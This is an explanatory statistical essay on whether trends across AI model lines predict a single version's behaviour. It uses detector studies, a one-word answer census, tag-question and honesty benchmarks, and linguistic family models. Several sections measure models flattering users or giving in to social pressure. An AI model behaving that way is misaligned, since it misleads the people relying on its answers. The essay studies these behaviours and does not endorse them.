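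To find out why judgements got worse, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models. With UMBRELA, the most common diagnosis, made in 31% of the losses, was that the newer model had given too much weight to one keyword or detail. With EXAM, the final grade contradicted the model's own reasoning in 18% of the losses. The researchers checked 50 of these diagnoses by hand and agreed with them. But Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the models tested, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

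### Detectors built on past versions

Some tools depend on new versions behaving like old ones. One example is the detectors that scientific journals and conferences use to estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used a commercial detector to check the papers submitted to one track, and turned down 178 papers before they reached reviewers. A detector has to be trained on text from existing versions, but authors start using a new version as soon as it comes out.

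In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how much this matters. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal, all published before ChatGPT existed. They then trained detectors on the rewrites, setting each to flag about 1% of human-written abstracts.

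Twenty of the versions could be tested with a detector trained only on earlier versions from the same company. For 18 of them, the detector caught between 85.5% and almost all of the rewrites, with a median of 95.4%. But it caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026. No reasonable prediction interval based on the other 18 results would have included either figure. A bell curve is a poor description of a record with many small changes and an occasional very large one.

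The name Muse-Glimmer was some warning, because the model belongs to a new line and the detector had been trained on Llama models. There was no such warning in the name GPT-5, whose detector had been trained on earlier models in the same GPT line.

Word frequencies were a better warning. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word, and GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from any earlier version by the same company. Across all pairs of versions, the more their word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). A sample of a new version's writing may therefore be enough to show whether the old results still apply, although Nakajima and Mizuno haven't yet tested this on newer releases.

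A single detector trained on all 23 versions missed only 2.8% of the median version's rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though its training data included some of them. Flagging every abstract that at least one of 23 separate detectors flagged caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. However, it also flagged 11.9% of the abstracts that people had written, because each detector added its own false alarms.

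Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used, wrongly flagged only one in 5,000 human-written abstracts. But it labelled 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites as fully human, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's. An editor who knew only its average accuracy would not know that it missed about four in five abstracts rewritten by one of the newest models.

### Why not test the version directly?

Most of these difficulties disappear if someone can test the version. A thousand independent replies from V would put its flattery rate within about 2.4 points either way, while the line's average left a range of 60 points. The replies would also show at once whether V was an exception like Qwen3. People who study past elections can't run such a test. King gives the example of Germans who voted for the Nazi party. Most had died by the time he wrote, and they could hardly have been expected to answer a survey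 honestly. Anyone who can send prompts to a version should test it before trying ecological inference.

However, nobody can now run the version of Pangram's detector that Nakajima and Mizuno tested on the model versions they left out, because Pangram retired it on 30 September 2026, soon after they finished. They also excluded Claude because of Anthropic's requirements and how they planned to use the models' output. Their only guide to how well detectors would work on Claude is therefore their results for three other companies' models, and the differences between those companies' results suggest that this guide is poor.

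People sometimes have to make a decision about a version before they can test it. A hospital may sign a contract for a service whose next version doesn't exist yet, and a journal may receive manuscripts written with a version released the day before. The line's record is then the best evidence available, but the prediction interval shows that it leaves a lot of uncertainty about how a single version will behave. The hospital's contract could require a test of each new version before the hospital has to use it.

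Testing V on the testers' own prompts doesn't measure its rate in last month's real conversations. An outsider who has only the line's total for the month can calculate just the Duncan-Davis bounds on that rate, unless the provider publishes a separate count for each version.

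## Do patterns found across lines hold within each line?

A correlation across groups can differ from the correlation across their members. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed how large the difference can be, using the 1930 US census. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals, but 0.77 when calculated from each state's percentages and 0.95 when calculated from percentages for the Census Bureau's nine large regions.

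For immigrants, the correlation even changed sign. Immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born in the US (a correlation of 0.12), but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.53). Immigrants tended to settle in states where most other people could read.

The same thing can happen with AI models. For example, Parikh's study of models under social pressure found a correlation of −0.67 between release date and giving in, calculated across all the companies' models. This doesn't show by itself that GPT or Claude gives in less with each release.

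### Splitting a trend in two

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. For each model, multiply the distance of its release date from the average date by the distance of its score from the average score. The covariance is the average of these products, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If each line counts in proportion to its number of versions, the covariance splits exactly into two parts:

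total covariance = covariance between the lines' averages + average covariance within lines

Robinson's figures for states use only the part between groups, while his figures for individuals use the total.

Suppose one line released versions at dates 1, 2 and 3 that flatter users in 40%, 42% and 44% of replies, and another line released versions at dates 4, 5 and 6 that flatter users in 10%, 12% and 14%. A single linear trend fitted to all six versions falls by about 7.3 points per date, even though flattery rises by 2 points with each new release within both lines.

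| Part | Sum of products | Sum of squared date differences | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between lines | −135 | 13.5 | −10 |
| Within lines | 8 | 4 | +2 |
| Total | −127 | 17.5 | −7.3 |

Each slope is the sum of products divided by the sum of squared date differences, so the pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope between the two lines (−10) and the slope within them (+2). The −10 gets 77% of the weight because most of the variation in dates is between the lines.

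Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Both slopes are correct. The pooled trend shows whether recent chatbots flatter less than older ones, but a customer of the second line who expects its next version to flatter less will probably be disappointed.

Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) show in *Can you Trust the Trend?* that a pooled trend is always the average trend within the groups plus a composition effect, the term for the changing mix of groups. A reversal requires that the mix change over time and that the groups differ from one another at the same point in time. If both lines in the example had released their versions at dates 1, 2 and 3, the mix would have stayed constant and the pooled slope would have been +2.

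A study of Reddit found that the average comment got shorter over time, although comments got longer within every group of users who had joined in the same year. Early users wrote longer comments, and they made up a shrinking share of the site as others joined.

Members can also leave a group. Alipourfard and colleagues give the example of released prisoners, who return to prison less often as time passes. This can happen even if nobody reforms, because those who reoffend drop out of the group. Model testers have a similar problem if providers withdraw badly behaved versions sooner, because the remaining old versions then look better than their generation was as a whole.

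Alipourfard and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for reversals by comparing the sign of the pooled trend with the signs of the trends within groups. It counts any trend that isn't statistically significant as zero. That works for the millions of answers on the question-and-answer site they studied, but it would falsely report many reversals in model lines, because the trend in a line with three or four versions is rarely significant, even when it has the same sign as the pooled trend.

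A simpler approach is to subtract each line's average from the scores of its versions and then look for a trend in what remains.

### The one-word census

Parikh did this in the one-word census, which measures how conventional a model's answers are. The census put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each, and allowed only one word in reply. Each request has many correct answers, so accuracy hardly comes into it. The score for an answer is its surprisal, measured in bits:

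surprisal = −log₂ ((times other models gave this answer + 1) / (number of other models' answers + number of different answers))

Suppose the other models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", 790 of which were "oak", and there were ten different answers in all. A model scores 0.09 bits if it also says "oak" and 9.7 bits if it names a tree no other model named. Without the added 1, the second score would be infinite. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are typically half as common among other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

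Parikh looked for a trend within lines using the 58 models from Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek. He removed each line's average and found a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal, so later versions tended to give more conventional answers. A permutation test that shuffled the release order within each line gave a p-value of 0.042.

However, release order is mixed up with tier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.11 bits and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.63, so a series that starts with a Pro model and continues with Flash models will fall by about half a bit even if neither tier changes. When Parikh compared small models only with each other, and flagships likewise, the correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42). A single correction for size might not have worked, because size can have opposite effects in different lines, as it did in Vega-Barbas and colleagues' study of sixteen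 models.

The overall correlation is weak, but individual lines show strong trends. Within a tier, surprisal still fell with release order in Gemini's Flash models (−0.89), Qwen's flagships (−0.70), Grok (−0.60) and GPT (−0.47), but it rose among Claude's flagships (+0.40). Averaging the trends within lines avoids Simpson's paradox, but the average may not describe any single line.

Claude's scores at first fell like those of the other lines, from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, and were still only 1.21 for Opus 4.8. Then Fable 5 scored 1.76, Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times, so its unusual answers were stable preferences. But the reversal was uneven, since Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all scored between 1.19 and 1.35.

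Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40 (p = 0.014). With tiers mixed, it is −0.42 without Claude (p = 0.005) and −0.43 if Claude's series stops just before Fable 5 (p = 0.001). Parikh chose these exclusions after seeing the data and calls them exploratory. Excluding the line that contradicts a trend nearly always makes the trend look stronger. If any of the six lines could have been excluded, a Bonferroni correction raises the within-tier p-value from 0.014 to 0.084. Parikh's conclusion that surprisal declined in four of the six lines and that Claude reversed seems fair.

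A single release can change a model line's score substantially. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, a larger gap than the one between the most and least conventional Claude models. V3.2 descends from the same base model through further training, so the change must come from what DeepSeek did after training the base model. Much of the increase came from a wider spread of answers. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. The next generation, V4, scored between 1.8 and 1.9.

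Serving settings may also contribute to the trends. Parikh tested 25 models with reasoning switched on, as providers serve them by default, and again with it switched off. The models averaged 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. If newer versions reason by default more often than older ones, that alone could make a line more conventional.

### Family habits without a family trend

Versions of the same line share particular habits, even though the lines don't follow a common trend. To test this, Parikh ignored the most common answer in each category, since two models that both say "oak" needn't be related. Parikh then counted how often each pair of models gave the same less common answer, giving rarer answers more weight. Of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 had a relative as their nearest neighbour.

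Chance would produce about 43 matches. That number is high because relatives also tend to be alike in how often they avoid the obvious answer and how obscure their alternatives are, and the simulation kept those tendencies while redrawing only the particular words. The 13 extra matches are about six times the typical chance error, so relatives do share specific words. However, the evidence appears only when pairs are pooled, as none of the 5,460 individual pairs stood out after the same adjustments.

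Since surprisal compares a model with all the others, a model's score could also change because the other models changed. Parikh checked this with 41 models tested both in July 2026 and in September or October. On a measure that is zero for identical sets of answers, the answers from the two periods differed by 0.031 bits per category, barely more than the 0.028 between two random halves of the same runs. The most common answer changed in only two of 31 categories, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects.

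Recent models also outnumber the rest of the panel, which alone could make them look typical. Parikh therefore rescored every model against panels with equal numbers of models from three periods. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.986), so the excess of recent models probably doesn't explain the trends.

### A trend that appears in every line

The results were more consistent in Parikh's tag-question study. Adding "right?" to a question made early Claude, GPT and Qwen models agree more often and later ones less often. The effect fell by 39 percentage points in Claude, 32 in GPT (from +4 to −28) and 27 in Qwen (from +16 to −11).

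Two more models came out during the study, and both fitted the trend. Predictions like this are valuable because nobody can choose the trend to suit results that don't exist yet. But two successes are modest evidence, because if each new release were equally likely to move in either direction, both would move in the expected direction a quarter of the time.

Release date is confounded with size and tier here, as in the census. But tier alone seems less likely to explain swings of 27 to 39 points with the same change of sign in every line. The studies' results may differ because companies deliberately train their models not to flatter users, whereas Parikh sees no sign that companies track how conventional one-word answers are. A shared goal could move all the lines in the same direction, though neither study tested this.

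The trend also depends on the wording. When "maybe?" replaced "right?", all 45 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. This compares each model with itself, so the mix of lines in the panel can't explain the increase. However, "maybe?" also weakens the claim, which makes it easier to accept. The reversal therefore doesn't show that newer versions resist every kind of pressure to agree.

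### Four improvements out of four

Testers often have only two versions of each line to compare. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave fourteen models 3,000 questions that the models should mostly have been unable to answer. Some were about invented people or places, and others were about very obscure facts or about events that happened after the model's training. The rest were about details that the researchers had blacked out of a document.

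Their score for epistemic honesty runs from 0 to 1. It combines how often a model holds back or hedges (30%), how often it avoids stating a falsehood without qualification (45%), and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers (25%).

In all four pairs of models from the same family, the newer model scored higher, by 0.052 on average. The gains, calculated from the published scores, were about 0.02 for Claude Sonnet, 0.03 for Claude Haiku, 0.07 for Llama and 0.09 for the small GPT models. With so many questions, chance is unlikely to explain any single gain, and all four 95% intervals exclude zero.

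There are only four observations, one per pair of versions, for the separate question of whether newer versions improve in general. If a newer version were as likely to do worse as better, the four pairs could turn out in 2⁴ = 16 equally likely ways. All four improve in one of these and all four decline in another, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125. Asking each model more questions wouldn't lower this minimum, but adding pairs would. If there were six pairs and all improved, the p-value would be 2/64, or 0.031.

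Şenol and colleagues had planned eight pairs, which could have given a p-value as low as 0.008. They lost one pair because DeepSeek-V3 was no longer available and another because GPT-5.5 didn't return answers reliably. They lost two more because the study required reasoning to be switched off, and the newer Gemini model couldn't run that way.

Differences between lines were far larger than the gains from newer versions. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, scored 0.78, while the much newer GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.41. That gap is about seven times the average gain, so a pooled comparison of old and new models would mostly reflect which companies the old models came from.

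Comparing versions of the same line can also remove some measurement errors. People checked 560 of the answers and found that the program classifying them had understated how often models held back. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.116 smaller for Claude than for the other models, which exaggerates Claude's lead. If the error is the same for two Claude versions, it cancels out in the comparison between them.

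Every model was asked about the same recent events, so the gap between the end of training and the events was longer for older models. That gap may also explain some of the difference between generations within each pair.

### How many versions are really independent?

Adding more versions of the same line helps less than it seems to, because related versions partly repeat the same information. For an average over models, n versions of one line are worth about

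n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models, where r is the intraclass correlation. Ten versions with r = 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent models, and even a thousand would be worth no more than two. With r = 0, all ten count in full.

For the 58 models in the census, a rough calculation from the published scores gives an r of about 0.2. Claude's fifteen versions would then count as about four independent models, and all 58 models as about twenty. But most of the correlation comes from DeepSeek, whose models score higher than the rest. Without DeepSeek, r is about zero and the fifteen Claude versions count as fifteen. Because the census covers only six lines, the effective sample size is very uncertain.

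This formula doesn't apply to a trend within a line, because a level that all the versions share cancels out. The probability that a trend appears by chance depends on whether each version resembles the one just before it. Suppose the scores of a line's five versions either rise every time or fall every time. If every order of the five scores were equally likely, this would happen by chance once in 60 cases. If each version starts from its predecessor's score and moves up or down at random, it would happen once in 8.

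Parikh's shuffles treat every order as equally likely, but if successive versions inherit much of their behaviour, the true p-value for the trend across tiers is probably higher than 0.042. A trend in a single line needs even more caution, since a few random steps in the same direction can look like the result of a company's policy.

### What linguists do with language families

Linguists have studied this problem for much longer, because related languages resemble each other too. If Spanish and Portuguese share two features, they may have inherited both from Latin, so the two languages don't count as separate pieces of evidence that the features belong together.

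Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, tests two claims. One is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The other is that languages that put grammatical markers at the start of a word also tend to put words like "in" before the noun and not after it. Jäger's model describes each language's position on both features as

overall mean + the family's part + the language's own part

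and estimates one correlation for the families' parts and another for the languages' own parts.

| Correlation | Speakers and sounds | Prefixes and prepositions |
|---|---|---|
| All languages pooled | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Between families | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Within families | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| Between families, using a family tree | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Within families, using a family tree | −0.04 | 0.35 |

Language families with more speakers per language tend to have more sounds, but this relationship disappears within families. Jäger concludes that population does not directly affect the number of sounds, and that population and sound count both probably reflect geography and historical accidents. Someone who saw only the pooled correlation of 0.39 might expect a language to gain sounds as its population grows.

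For prefixes and prepositions, the simpler model's within-family estimate of 0.50 has a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.98, which is too wide to show whether a relationship exists within families. One weakness of the model is that it treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek, because all three are Indo-European. It also assumes that languages in a young family are as similar to each other as languages in an ancient one.

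Jäger therefore added a family tree. In this version, features drift at random along the branches but tend to return towards a long-run average, so languages become less alike the longer ago they separated. The interval for the correlation within families narrowed to between 0.07 and 0.62, which excludes zero. This correlation is between changes, so a language that moves towards prefixes also tends to move towards prepositions.

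A similar model for AI would treat versions as languages and lines as families. It could test, for example, whether versions that become more conventional than their predecessors also become less willing to contradict users. It would also need to include tier, because tier mattered so much in the census.

The tree would be hard to draw, because outsiders mostly don't know how closed models descend from one another. Testers could perhaps build one from models' rare answers, as Jäger built his from word lists. They would have to leave out the behaviour they wanted to study, or the tree would already contain the result. Jäger has to reconstruct the features of lost ancestral languages, but testers can often still question earlier versions of a model.

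Languages also borrow from their neighbours, which Jäger's model leaves out. Something similar happens when a company trains an AI model on another model's output, or on web pages that chatbots helped to write. Two lines could then change together without any common ancestor or shared policy.

The hardest requirement to meet is having enough lines. Jäger used 1,182 languages from many families for the question about sounds. With six lines, a correlation between their averages has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. New versions come out every few weeks, but they add almost nothing to the comparison across lines unless they belong to new lines.
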